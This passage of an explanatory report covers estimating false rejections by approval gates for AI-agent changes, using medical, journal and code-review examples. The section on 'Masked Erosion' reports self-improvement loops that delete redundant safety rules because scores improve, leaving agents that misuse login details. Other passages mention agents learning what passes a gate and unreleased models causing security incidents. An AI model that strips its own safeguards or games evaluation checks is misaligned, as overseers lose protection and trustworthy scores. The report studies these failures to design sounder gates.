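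The records can't show which limit is right, so it has to come from another source, such as an earlier re-test or experience with a similar gate. The developer can instead calculate the breakdown point, which is the multiplier at which the conclusion would change. Approving all the rejected changes would break even if 60% of them were beneficial, which is 0.63 times the 95% rate among approved changes. It would therefore do more harm than good if the rejected changes were less than 0.63 times as likely to be beneficial as the approved ones. Engineers who disagree about the gate can at least argue about whether a ratio that low is plausible.

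The developer can set a separate limit for each kind of change. Without any assumptions, the 200 marginal changes are worth between −600 and +400. If they are 70% to 100% as likely to be beneficial as approved changes, they are worth between +65 and +350, so the developer should loosen the gate. A 70% lower limit would be hard to defend for all 900 rejections, but it is more believable for changes that nearly passed.

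These limits also rely on overlap. Below a fixed threshold, there are no approved changes with the same score, so there is no success rate to apply the multipliers to. The developer has to use the rate for changes just above the threshold, which adds an assumption, or use the full range.

### Choosing an estimator

| What the records contain | What the developer can use |
|---|---|
| Random releases with logged probabilities | Weighting, even if reviewers had private information |
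| Some approvals of every kind of change, and no important unrecorded reasons | The doubly robust estimator |
| Unrecorded reasons, plus a useful feature that reviewers never saw | A shadow variable, if the gate also approved a fair number of harmful changes |
| Frequent use of reviewers' own judgement, plus a factor that affected approval but not value | The Heckman model |
| A fixed threshold on a recorded score | Changes that barely passed, to judge a slight loosening, and bounds for the rest |
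| Unanimous rejections | The reviewers' verdict if the fault is obvious, and bounds if it isn't |
| Only the decisions and the results of approved changes | Bounds and a breakdown point |

When the records permit more than one method, the developer should try them all, since the extra calculations take almost no work. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong. The developer should still calculate the breakdown point when the answers agree, because several methods can share the same false assumption.

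## Following rejected cases that happen anyway

A gate's records contain no outcomes for the cases it rejected, but other records sometimes do. A patient sent home without a test may return with a heart attack. A paper that one journal turned down may appear in another, and a reviewer may approve a patch that a colleague rejected months earlier. Following these cases needs no experiment and puts nobody at extra risk. However, the rejected cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample, so they usually differ from the rest.

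### Heart attacks among untested patients

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery at 2.9% of visits. They used either a stress test, which makes the heart work harder under observation, or catheterization, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries. After testing, 14.6% of these patients had a stent or heart surgery, which the researchers took as a sign that the test had found a blockage.

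The researchers trained a model to predict the result of a test from 16,405 recorded features, and sorted patients by predicted risk. Among tested patients, for whom they could compare costs and benefits directly, testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, well below a common limit of $150,000. But for the fifth with the lowest predicted risk, it cost $1,352,466 per year of life saved, and 62% of all tests were over the limit.

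Untested patients had no results to compare. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested would produce 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible, because doctors had seen information that wasn't in the model's data, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity). When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients. A model trained only on approved changes can likewise overestimate the value of rejected ones if reviewers saw information that isn't in its data.

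The researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and delayed diagnoses of a heart attack among untested patients over the next 30 days. Overall, 1.1% of these patients had one of these events, below the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. But the rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next-highest group.

These outcomes show that the patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped. A doctor might have recognised the risk and decided the patient was too frail for treatment. To check this, the researchers excluded everyone who had received an ECG, since doctors order one at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the remaining high-risk patients, 4.3% still had an adverse event.

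They also compared shifts with more testing to shifts with less, much as a developer can compare lenient and strict reviewers. Across all patients, more testing had no measurable effect on survival. But for the riskiest fifth, arriving during the highest-testing shifts rather than the lowest-testing ones reduced the death rate over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

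The hospital was therefore testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Telling doctors to test less would have saved money on low-risk patients, but doctors would have missed more heart attacks. An approval gate could have the same problem. If it approves too many prompt edits and too few code edits, moving its overall threshold in either direction will make one of those errors worse.

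The study provides convincing evidence that doctors missed patients who needed testing, but its estimates of how many range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number of patients tested, depending on which patients the researchers assumed would benefit. Except for deaths, the records include an adverse event only if the patient returned to the same hospital system, so the true rates of adverse events may be higher.

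### Faults that a rejected fix would have removed

Some rejected AI changes leave similar evidence, because when a gate rejects a fix, the fault stays in the system and may cause an incident later. To use this evidence, the developer has to log, before the gate decides, which fault each proposal is meant to fix. The developer also has to log the cause of every later incident. Whoever diagnoses an incident shouldn't see the list of rejected fixes first, because hindsight makes it easy to find one that seems relevant.

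Suppose a gate rejected 200 fixes, and 24 of the faults they targeted (12%) each caused an incident within a month. If an incident does 20 units of harm and adopting a fix does 1 unit on average, mostly through new bugs, then a fix that always works is worth adopting when the chance of an incident is above 5%. If only half the fixes would have worked, the threshold is 10%. In both cases, the gate was too strict on average. If only a third would have worked, the threshold is 15%, and rejecting the fixes as a group was the right decision. The developer can't tell from the incidents alone how many fixes would have worked, but could test this by replaying each incident with the rejected fix in place.

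This method finds only false rejections that are followed by an incident. It misses rejected changes that would have made the agent faster or given it a new skill, because rejecting them causes no incident.

### Manuscripts rejected by leading medical journals

Scientific journals are also gates, and authors often submit rejected papers elsewhere. *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) describes how Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals rejected 946 of them, and other journals later published 757 of those.

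Siler and colleagues used citations as a measure of quality and found that the journals had done fairly well overall. The accepted papers received more citations on average than the rejected ones, and papers with low scores from reviewers tended to receive fewer. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

That last result is only weak evidence of a bias against outstanding work. Rejected manuscripts made up 757 of the 819 that reached print, or 92%, so journals picking papers at random would still have had about a one in three chance of rejecting all 14. The result also gives no evidence that the editors could recognise such work.

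The journals may also have been selecting for something other than citations. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), executive editor of the *British Medical Journal*, replied that its editors look for research that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership. A specialised paper could attract hundreds of citations and still be a poor fit. A developer that follows rejected changes needs to measure them by what the gate was supposed to achieve, or it will count some correct rejections as mistakes.

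Rejection can also change a paper's later success. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, list three ways this can happen:

- Reviewers' comments may improve the paper.
- The paper comes out later. In their survey of ecologists, papers with at least one rejection took 478 days on average to reach print.
- It usually ends up in a less prominent journal, and authors tend to cite prominent journals more.

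The first effect makes the original rejection look like a worse mistake than it was, while the other two can hide a real mistake. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* offers some evidence of the first effect. It followed 456 manuscripts rejected by a journal of social simulation and found that those given more rounds of review and more detailed reports later gained more citations. The reviews may have improved the papers, but reviewers may also have spent more time on papers that were better to begin with.

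Studies disagree about the overall effect. *Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns* surveyed 923 biology journals and found that papers previously rejected elsewhere received more citations than papers submitted to the same journal first. Paine and Fox found the opposite for ecology papers that moved to a journal of similar prominence, which received 16.3% fewer citations. So a developer can't assume the bias runs in a particular direction.

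A separate problem is that rejected papers that are later published are probably better than those that never are. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports that 243 of 331 rejected manuscripts, or 73%, later appeared elsewhere. Those that editors had sent to reviewers were 1.5 times as likely to appear as those rejected without review. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience* follows 47 rejected manuscripts. Their authors gave up on nine, six of them because reviewers had found flaws that couldn't be repaired.

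Paine and Fox surveyed researchers about their published papers, so their data include no abandoned ones. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers in their data gained more citations than the median paper in the journal that rejected them. Including the abandoned papers would probably make the journals' rejections look even more accurate.

### Rejected changes that come back

A rejected AI change can get a second chance in three ways, and each needs its own records.

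| What happens to the rejected change | What to log |
|---|---|
| Its author resubmits it and the gate approves it | A link between the attempts, all the differences between them, the reviewer's comments, both dates, and the version of the system in place each time |
| Another team or developer adopts it | Everyone known to have tried it, including those who dropped it, what system they used it on, and how they measured the result |
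| Someone reverses the decision on appeal | Every appeal, including the failures, who decided it, any new evidence, and how the change performed in use |

The main problem with all three is that the rejected changes that go into use anyway aren't typical of rejected changes. The strict gate in the 1,000-change example rejected 305 beneficial changes and 595 harmful ones. Suppose 20% of the beneficial ones and 5% of the harmful ones later go into use unaltered, because people fight harder for good ideas. The developer will see about 91 changes, of which 61, or 67%, are beneficial. If it assumes that the same share of the other rejected changes is beneficial, it will estimate that the gate rejected 603 beneficial changes, almost twice the true number.

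The 61 successes still give a minimum for the number of beneficial changes the strict gate rejected. It approved 95, so its recall is at most 61%. This holds even if the returning changes are unusual, as long as they would have been just as beneficial when the gate first rejected them.

Resubmissions often fail that condition. An author may turn a harmful change into a beneficial one by fixing a bug the reviewer pointed out, in which case the original rejection was correct. The system may also have changed since the first decision. The developer should count unaltered resubmissions separately, and could re-test the original versions of altered ones.

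Unaltered resubmissions also show how consistent a gate is. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience* describes a manuscript that a journal immediately rejected, suggesting a change of focus. Its authors uploaded the same text again by mistake, and the journal sent it to reviewers and published it after revisions. But a second verdict isn't necessarily better than the first, since every new attempt gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck, so the developer still has to see how the change performs after approval.

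A team that adopts a change another team rejected has usually chosen one that suits its own system. A memory edit that helps a customer-service agent may be useless to a coding agent, in which case the coding team was right to reject it. Teams are also more likely to talk about successes than about changes they later removed. The best evidence comes from a team that has a similar system and records both, but even this team will have picked the changes that looked most promising.

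Appeals usually concern the original change, so improvements made after the rejection are less of a problem. But people mostly appeal when they expect to win. If authors appeal 10 of 100 rejections and win six, the 60% success rate is weak evidence about the other 90. If everyone had appealed, the number of reversals could have been anywhere from 6 to 96. The developer can narrow this range by asking the appeal panel to review a random sample of the rejections that nobody appealed. This doesn't expose users to the rejected changes, but the panel's opinion is only a second judgement, not an outcome.

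### Withdrawn and restored models

Developers make few decisions about whether to release a major model, and they can rarely make them at random. They can still learn something from decisions that somebody later reverses.

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on July 1. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

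Anthropic could use the 19-day interruption to estimate some of what the models were worth, by comparing customers who had relied on them with similar customers who used older models throughout. If the first group completed much less work than usual in late June and the second group didn't, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the short-term loss.

But this differs from the loss when a model is never released. A sudden withdrawal disrupts work that people have already built around the model. On the other hand, 19 days is too short to reveal the value of products that would have taken months to develop. Part of the loss also came from how Anthropic complied, because it cut off American customers too, whom the order didn't cover.

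We can learn even less from the interruption about what the order prevented. While the models were unavailable, nobody could observe how attackers would have used them. The period after July 1 may not show this either, because the models may not have returned on the same terms. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) attributes the reversal to stronger safeguards, which makes the restored models more like a revised manuscript than an unaltered one. If they do no harm, the order may have been unnecessary, or the safeguards may be working.

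They may also just have been lucky. If the original models would have enabled a serious attack once every 50 days on average, the chance of no such attack in the 19 days of the ban would still have been 68%. A June without an attack wouldn't have shown that the models were safe, even if the government hadn't banned them.

The reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was a mistake either. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the reversal followed a Commerce Department review of the national security concerns. A government can reasonably restrict a model while it investigates and lift the restriction when it has better information. To judge the original decision, we would need to know what officials knew on June 12 and whether they could have learned what they found out later without a ban.

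### Models that developers hold back

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the safety problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

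A company may still use a model internally while withholding it from the public, so the model can produce outcomes. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also caused serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These cases show that withheld models can do a lot of good and a lot of harm, but they don't show the average value of releasing one. Companies choose which successes to announce, and outsiders are more likely to hear about an incident if it affects them. Expert staff also use models differently from the public.

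Internal use also changes what the public loses when a company withholds a model. Anyone can read the proof without access to the model that helped produce it, so the public keeps that benefit but loses whatever other people would have done with the model. Similarly, withholding a model prevents only some of the harm. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

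The companies may release some of these models later, but the results will be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer delays a model by three months and spends that time repairing a fault that would have done 40 units of harm. After release, the model benefits users by 10 units a month. The delay lost users 30 units of benefit but prevented 40 units of harm, so it left them 10 units better off. The records after release will include the monthly benefit but not the avoided harm, so the delay will seem to be a loss of 30 units.

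Some delays begin even earlier. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first major stage of training, to allow for more security. During such a delay, the developer has no finished model to test or use internally, so it can't observe what it is giving up.

A developer can learn more from a delay by writing down in advance what harm it fears, how likely it thinks that harm is, and what evidence would change its mind. It can then compare these predictions with what it finds. For example, if it delays a model to build a filter against cyberattacks, it can use the filter's logs after release to count the blocked requests. Security experts can read a random sample of these and estimate how many were real attempted attacks, but they still won't know how many would have succeeded.

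## Using the estimate to set a gate's strictness

An estimate of how many good changes a gate rejects isn't enough to show that the gate is too strict. A looser gate would also approve more harmful changes, so the developer has to decide how much extra harm the missed improvements are worth.

### The break-even cost of a harmful approval

In the 1,000-change example, a random release showed that about 80% of the 200 marginal changes are beneficial, give or take 11 percentage points. At 80%, the 160 beneficial changes would gain 2 units each, so approving all 200 would break even if each of the 40 harmful ones lost 8 units (160 × 2 = 40 × 8). If harmful changes lose less than that, loosening the gate produces a net gain.

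If a share *p* of the extra approvals is beneficial and each harmful one costs *c*, the average extra approval is worth 2*p* − *c*(1 − *p*). This is zero when

$$c = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

The break-even cost is about 4 units if 69% of the marginal changes are beneficial and 20 if 91% are. A developer who puts the cost of a harmful change at 3 units, as the example does, can loosen the gate, and one who puts it at 30 should keep it as it is. At 10 units, loosening the gate is worthwhile only if more than 83% of the marginal changes are beneficial, and the estimate is too rough to show whether they are. To cut the margin of error to 3 points, the developer would have to release about 150 of the 200, which is most of the changes it was deciding whether to release.

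Approved changes can also have costs that the outcome measure omits, such as maintenance. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) simulates product tests in which 70% of the new versions make no difference. Rules that require evidence before launch do better overall once launching a version costs more than a few percent of a typical real effect. The marginal changes in the example gain 1 unit each on average, so approving them would be a net loss if upkeep cost more than 1 unit per change.

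The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how large a loss a gate's strictness implies. A developer who insists that 95% of marginal approvals be beneficial is acting as if a harmful one lost 38 units, or 19 times the gain from a beneficial one. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, did a similar calculation for product experiments at Netflix. For one group of experiments, the usual 5% significance threshold was the best choice only if losses counted about 60 times as much as gains. With equal weights, the best threshold was closer to 50%, and in a simulation the 5% rule gave up as much as 80% of the possible gain. The 5% threshold could also be justified if putting each idea into practice took the equivalent of roughly a year's work for several engineers.

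The best threshold depends on how good the proposals are. If their true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the test has a standard error of *s*, a gate that weighs gains and losses equally should approve any change whose measured gain is above

$$-\mu\,\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}$$

The 200-task test described earlier has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the average edit makes the agent 1 point worse, with a standard deviation of 3 points across edits, the best threshold is a measured gain of 0.8 points, which yields 0.47 points per proposed edit. A 5% significance test requires a measured gain of 4.5 points and yields 0.27 points per proposed edit. But if the average edit made the agent 5 points worse, the best threshold would be 4.1 points, and the 5% test would be about right.

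### Marginal and average rejections

The changes the strict gate rejects are worth −1.31 units on average. This average is a poor guide to the effect of loosening the gate slightly, because a slightly looser gate would approve only some of those changes. Suppose the developer loosens the gate in steps, and half of the 100 changes that come after the first 300 are beneficial.

| Changes approved so far | Beneficial share of the latest group | Value of the latest group | Total value | Average value per approval |
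|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 175 | 175 | +1.75 |
| 300 | 80% | 200 | 375 | +1.25 |
| 400 | 50% | −50 | 325 | +0.81 |
| 1,000 | 16% | −1,325 | −1,000 | −1.00 |

The developer should stop at 300. It would have stopped at 100 if it had used the average for rejected changes, and gone past 300 if it had used the average for approved changes, which is still positive at 400.

A gate's overall results are easily confused with the results of loosening it, as Meta's experience shows. Its RADAR system reviews code changes automatically and merges some without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company loosened one of RADAR's limits, from the 25% of changes with the lowest predicted risk to the lowest 50%. The paper reports that engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that production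 incidents were one fiftieth as common. Both figures cover all 535,000 changes that RADAR had reviewed, not just the ones that the looser limit let in.

If the newly eligible changes made up a quarter of the total and engineers reverted none of the rest, the new group's revert rate could be a third higher than that of changes outside RADAR. The same calculation for incidents gives at most 8% of the outside rate, which is more reassuring. However, RADAR sends risky changes to human reviewers, so the changes it handles would have lower revert and incident rates than those it leaves out even if its reviews added nothing.

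Averages can also mislead a developer who compares groups. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain that two groups of borrowers can repay at different rates even if the lender holds both to the same standard, because one group may contain more very safe applicants. They found that this problem can produce misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops. Suppose a gate approves any change with at least a 60% chance of being beneficial. If one agent's approved changes each have a 95% chance and another's each have a 65% chance, the second agent's will turn out to be beneficial much less often, even though the gate applies the same threshold to both.

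With human reviewers, there is no clear boundary between marginal changes and the rest. *Treatment effects at the margin* (2025), an economics paper on hiring, argues that dividing cases into marginal and non-marginal is arbitrary when a policy shifts everyone's probabilities. Asking reviewers to be more lenient might raise one change's chance of approval from 20% to 50% and another's from 80% to 85%. The developer should then weight each change's value by the increase in its chance of approval, here 30 and 5 percentage points.

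### Harms that a looser gate lets through

The break-even calculation depends on an estimate of harm that is often too low, partly because rolling back a change doesn't reverse what it has already done. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested approved prompt edits on a simulated airline service agent. While in place, the edits altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal run-to-run variation. About as many tasks improved as got worse, so the average score barely moved. If the agent had wrongly cancelled a real customer's booking, restoring the old prompt would not have restored the booking.

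A looser gate may also attract worse proposals. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that sets a significance threshold and companies that decide whether to pay for a trial. It proves that a looser threshold makes it worthwhile for companies with less effective products to apply. An AI agent needs little effort to make a proposal, but it can learn what passes. The looser gate in the example approves 7.5% of harmful proposals. If it attracted 500 more harmful proposals a year, about 38 would pass and do 113 units of harm, more than half of the 200 units the developer expected to gain. The estimate of 80% would not reflect this change, because it comes from proposals that agents made under the strict gate.

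Agents can also try the same idea many times. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, concluded that the 5% threshold may be too conservative in some settings, but suggested that companies may use it as makeshift protection against teams that keep testing variants until one passes. That protection is more valuable when an agent can produce hundreds of variants overnight.

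### Safeguards that disappear unnoticed

The most worrying harms are those the outcome measure misses entirely. *Masked Erosion* (So et al.) studies one such case. An agent's instructions often contain several rules against the same harm, and if one is enough to prevent it, deleting another makes no visible difference. A gate may then approve the deletion because the shorter instructions score slightly better, leaving the agent without its backup rule.

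The researchers used two simulated environments, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards. In AppWorld, the harm was using another person's login details, and in OpsSim it was deleting system entries that were still in use. They measured the harm under all 16 combinations of safeguards, then ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 loops, every proposal deleted one safeguard.

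In AppWorld, either of two safeguards was enough to protect an agent running on DeepSeek. The greedy rule approved 15 of 24 deletions that removed one safeguard but left the other in place, and five of its six loops ended with the agent unprotected. A paired significance test approved 2 of 42 such deletions, and none of its six loops ended with the agent unprotected. This is good evidence for a strict gate when a deletion has little effect on the score and would pass mainly by luck.

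Testing for the harm itself didn't solve the problem. In one loop, a gate that checked for misuse on every relevant task approved three deletions in a row. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its original model, but in 57.5% with a weaker one. With two stronger models it did so in at most 5% of runs, so the danger depends on which model the operator switches to.

Strictness also failed to preserve safeguards that got in the way of the agent's work. In OpsSim, with only three steps allowed per task, the full set of safeguards cut DeepSeek's success rate from 100% to 30%. Deleting some of them really did raise the success rate, so a better test was more likely to approve the deletion. When one safeguard lowered the agent's success rate by 15 points, all six loops with 20 test tasks per decision kept their protection, while all six with 40 tasks lost it.

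So and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to make the safety text uneditable. In OpsSim, freezing only the most important rule kept all six loops protected and lowered success by 5 points. The second was to approve an edit only if the agent would stay safe after losing any one of its remaining safeguards. This also kept every loop protected, but it lowered success by 35 points in OpsSim, though not at all in AppWorld.

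Because the researchers planted nearly all of the deletions, the results don't show how often this happens in practice. They also ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times without planting anything. It kept 33 of 181 valid proposals and left every login rule unchanged. But two of the three final agents had gained an instruction elsewhere to use the stored login details, and both sometimes misused them under the weaker model.

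In a random release, the developer could easily count such a deletion among the 160 beneficial changes, since the agent does better and nothing goes wrong during the trial. If just one of the 200 marginal changes led to an incident with a loss of more than 200 units, the developer would have been better off with the strict gate.

### Evidence for a low false-approval rate

A judge that has never made a bad approval may have been tested on too few failed tasks for a developer to loosen the gate safely. Wang and Qi calculate that the judge must correctly mark about 59 separate tasks that the agent failed, without a mistake, to show that its false-approval rate is at most 5%. That many are needed because a judge with a true rate of 5% would still have about a 5% chance of marking all 59 correctly.

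As with re-testing, repeated runs of the same task don't count as separate evidence. In Wang and Qi's study, an AI judge graded 80 runs of the airline agent, four on each of 20 tasks. It passed 10% of the failed runs and rejected 21% of the successful ones. Counting each run separately would put the upper limit on the false approval rate at 20%, but all four false approvals came from the same task, so the rate could be as high as about 37%.

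Another automatic check had nearly the same overall accuracy as the judge but the opposite balance of errors, with 21% false approvals and 12% false rejections. If those rates applied to the 1,000 proposed changes, the check would approve 36 more beneficial changes than the judge and 66 more harmful ones. It would be the better gate only if approving a harmful change did less than about 1.1 units of damage. With just 20 tasks, though, the difference between the two may be due to chance.

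It also helps to check that the gate's score responds to quality at all. Wang and Qi's own platform had an AI judge that was supposed to mark down training sets dominated by a few examples. In one common setup, it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. Lowering such a gate's threshold has no effect until the threshold reaches 0.25, when the gate switches from rejecting everything to approving everything. Wang and Qi caught the fault by deleting the information about balance and seeing that the score stayed the same.

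### What strictness costs

Delay is the easiest loss to see. Amazon's Prime Video stops all code deployments during major live events, although only about 5% of its code changes cause incidents. That is 19 safe changes for every risky one, so a complete freeze is worthwhile only if an incident does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a safe change. That could well be true during a big football match, when the delay is short and millions of people are watching.

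A more selective gate makes a complete freeze harder to justify. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that flags risky changes at Prime Video for human review. The model caught 79% of risky changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. For every 1,000 changes, that leaves about 947 safe and 11 risky ones unflagged. Freezing those as well would be worthwhile only if an incident did about 89 times as much harm as a safe change does good. The researchers tested the model on past changes, so its accuracy during a live event could be lower.

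Meta has tried something similar. Meta (2025) reports that during a major partner event in 2024, its engineers merged more than 10,000 lower-risk changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, "with minimal production impact". The company doesn't say how large the impact was or what the changes were worth, so outsiders can't do the break-even calculation.

The loss from delays also grows over time when improvements build on one another. Suppose approved changes make an agent 2% more productive each month under a strict gate and 4% under a looser one. The agent under the looser gate would be 26% more productive than the other after one year and 59% more productive after two. A study that measures only the first few months will miss most of this difference. Harmful changes can compound too, so the 4% must be the net gain after including their effects.

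Agents and reviewers also spend effort on proposals that never pass. If writing and reviewing each of the 1,000 proposals takes effort worth 0.2 units, the total is 200 units under either gate. After subtracting that effort, the looser gate still gains 175 units, but the strict one loses 25, and a developer seeing that loss might wrongly conclude that the agent's proposals weren't worth having. Good proposals that a strict gate discourages are also losses. Hossain and colleagues count it as an error when a maker never submits an effective product, just as when the regulator rejects one.

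### When later proposals replace a rejected one

Rejecting a good change does little harm if an equally good one soon follows, which may be one reason TRUST lost so little despite its low recall. If a gate has a 29% chance of approving a particular improvement and the agent proposes an equivalent edit every month, the developer loses about a fifth of a year's benefit on average, compared with 71% if the agent proposes it only once.

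The loss is also small when the candidates perform similarly. In the airline experiment, the best of eight candidate prompts was only 6.9 points better than the average one, so choosing at random would have lost little.

Replacement works poorly if the gate rejects a good idea for the same reason every time. For example, a gate that always marks down unfamiliar designs will reject the tenth version of an idea as well as the first. Replacement is also slow if the idea is rare or each attempt is expensive, as with a new model version. A developer can check whether replacement is happening by sampling rejected changes and looking for later approvals that fixed the same fault.

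### Other ways to lose fewer good changes

Lowering the threshold lets in more good changes and more bad ones. A larger test set can reduce both wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals, but only if the test measures the right thing. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of an AI judge that recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's. A true gain of 2 points then shows up as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding tasks makes the wrong estimate more precise. The OpsSim results are another reason to freeze safety rules before enlarging the test set.

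Re-testing near misses takes less testing than evaluating every edit more thoroughly. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), which deals with a similar approval problem in manufacturing, finds that as the gate gets stricter, false rejections increase most among processes just good enough to pass. In the earlier example of 100 edits that each make an agent 3 points better, the paired test rejected about 55 that had scored higher than the old version. If those 55 were re-tested on 1,000 new tasks, about 44 would pass, raising the number of approved edits from 29 to 73. Out of 100 edits that make no difference, the two stages together would approve only about seven.

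Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes a similar rule with three outcomes. In an example with a customer-support agent, the developer adopts a change if its test score rises by at least 2.94 points, rejects it if the score falls by at least 3.02, and tries it on some users if the result is in between. About 80% of changes go to the user trial. If past test scores don't predict how changes perform with users, the rule sends every change to a user trial, as it did with 183 experiments on news headlines.

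Waiting for more data can also prevent bad approvals. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) compares decisions made on day 7 of 345 experiments with the results on day 14. A rule of thumb would have launched 78 changes early, 50 of which made no clear difference. A rule that predicted the final result would have launched 26, of which 8 made no clear difference. It would have left the uncertain experiments running.

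Reversible trials reduce the harm from each mistake. Suppose a trial on a few users catches 30 of the 40 harmful marginal changes after they have done a tenth of their harm. The total harm then equals that of 13 unchecked changes instead of 40, and the break-even harm per unchecked change rises from 8 units to about 25. To reverse a change, the developer has to keep a copy of the old version. Wang and Qi found that restoring a saved prompt brought back the agent's original behaviour, but that prompts written afterwards to undo a change did not.

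The developer can also set a different threshold for each class of change. In a class where each beneficial change gains 2 units, the required share of beneficial changes is *c* / (*c* + 2).

| Imaginary class of change | Cost of a harmful approval | Share that must be beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of internal summaries | 1 | 33% |
| Ordinary prompt edits | 3 | 60% |
| Rules for issuing refunds | 18 | 90% |
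| Access to customer accounts | 198 | 99% |

Showing that 99% of a class is beneficial takes about 300 changes without a failure, so for the last class the developer will probably have to rely on human judgement. Meta's RADAR already treats classes differently. By default, a change written by an engineer can skip review before merging only if it is among the 5% with the lowest predicted risk. In some parts of the company, the limit is 20% for most AI-written changes and 50% for those from sources with a good record. Adams and colleagues add that some of these sources must go 60 days without an incident to qualify, and that each has a daily cap.

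The developer should define the classes before looking at the results. Schultzberg constructs two classes in which test scores do not predict real outcomes, though the two appear strongly related when the classes are combined. A gate set on the combined data to keep bad approvals below 5% allows 10.6% in one of the classes.

### A one-page report

Whoever sets the threshold needs the estimate and its weaknesses on the same page. The entries below are for the 1,000-change example.

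| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Gate and period | Strict gate, January to December. It approved 100 of 1,000 proposals. |
| What the gate rejected | 900 changes: 200 that the looser gate would approve and 700 that it would also reject. |
| How we drew the sample | Software chose 50 of the 200 at random. We logged the one-in-four probability beforehand. Reviewers vetoed none, and we counted every change that we rolled back. |
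| Outcome measure | Extra tasks solved per day, compared with similar users on the old version. |
| Estimate with 95% interval | 80% beneficial (69% to 91%). Approving all 200 would gain 200 units (90 to 310). |
| Break-even cost | 8 units per harmful approval (4 to 20). Our own figure is 3, based on last year's incidents. |
| Assumptions | Next year's proposals will be of similar quality under a looser gate. The changes don't affect one another. The trial was long enough for harm to appear. |
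| Classes left unmeasured | The other 700 rejected changes, all edits to safety rules, and new model versions. |
| Decision | Use the looser gate for prompt and code edits. Keep safety rules frozen. |
| Next check | In three months, using a random sample of both newly approved and still rejected changes. Return to the strict gate if fewer than 60% of the newly approved ones are beneficial. |
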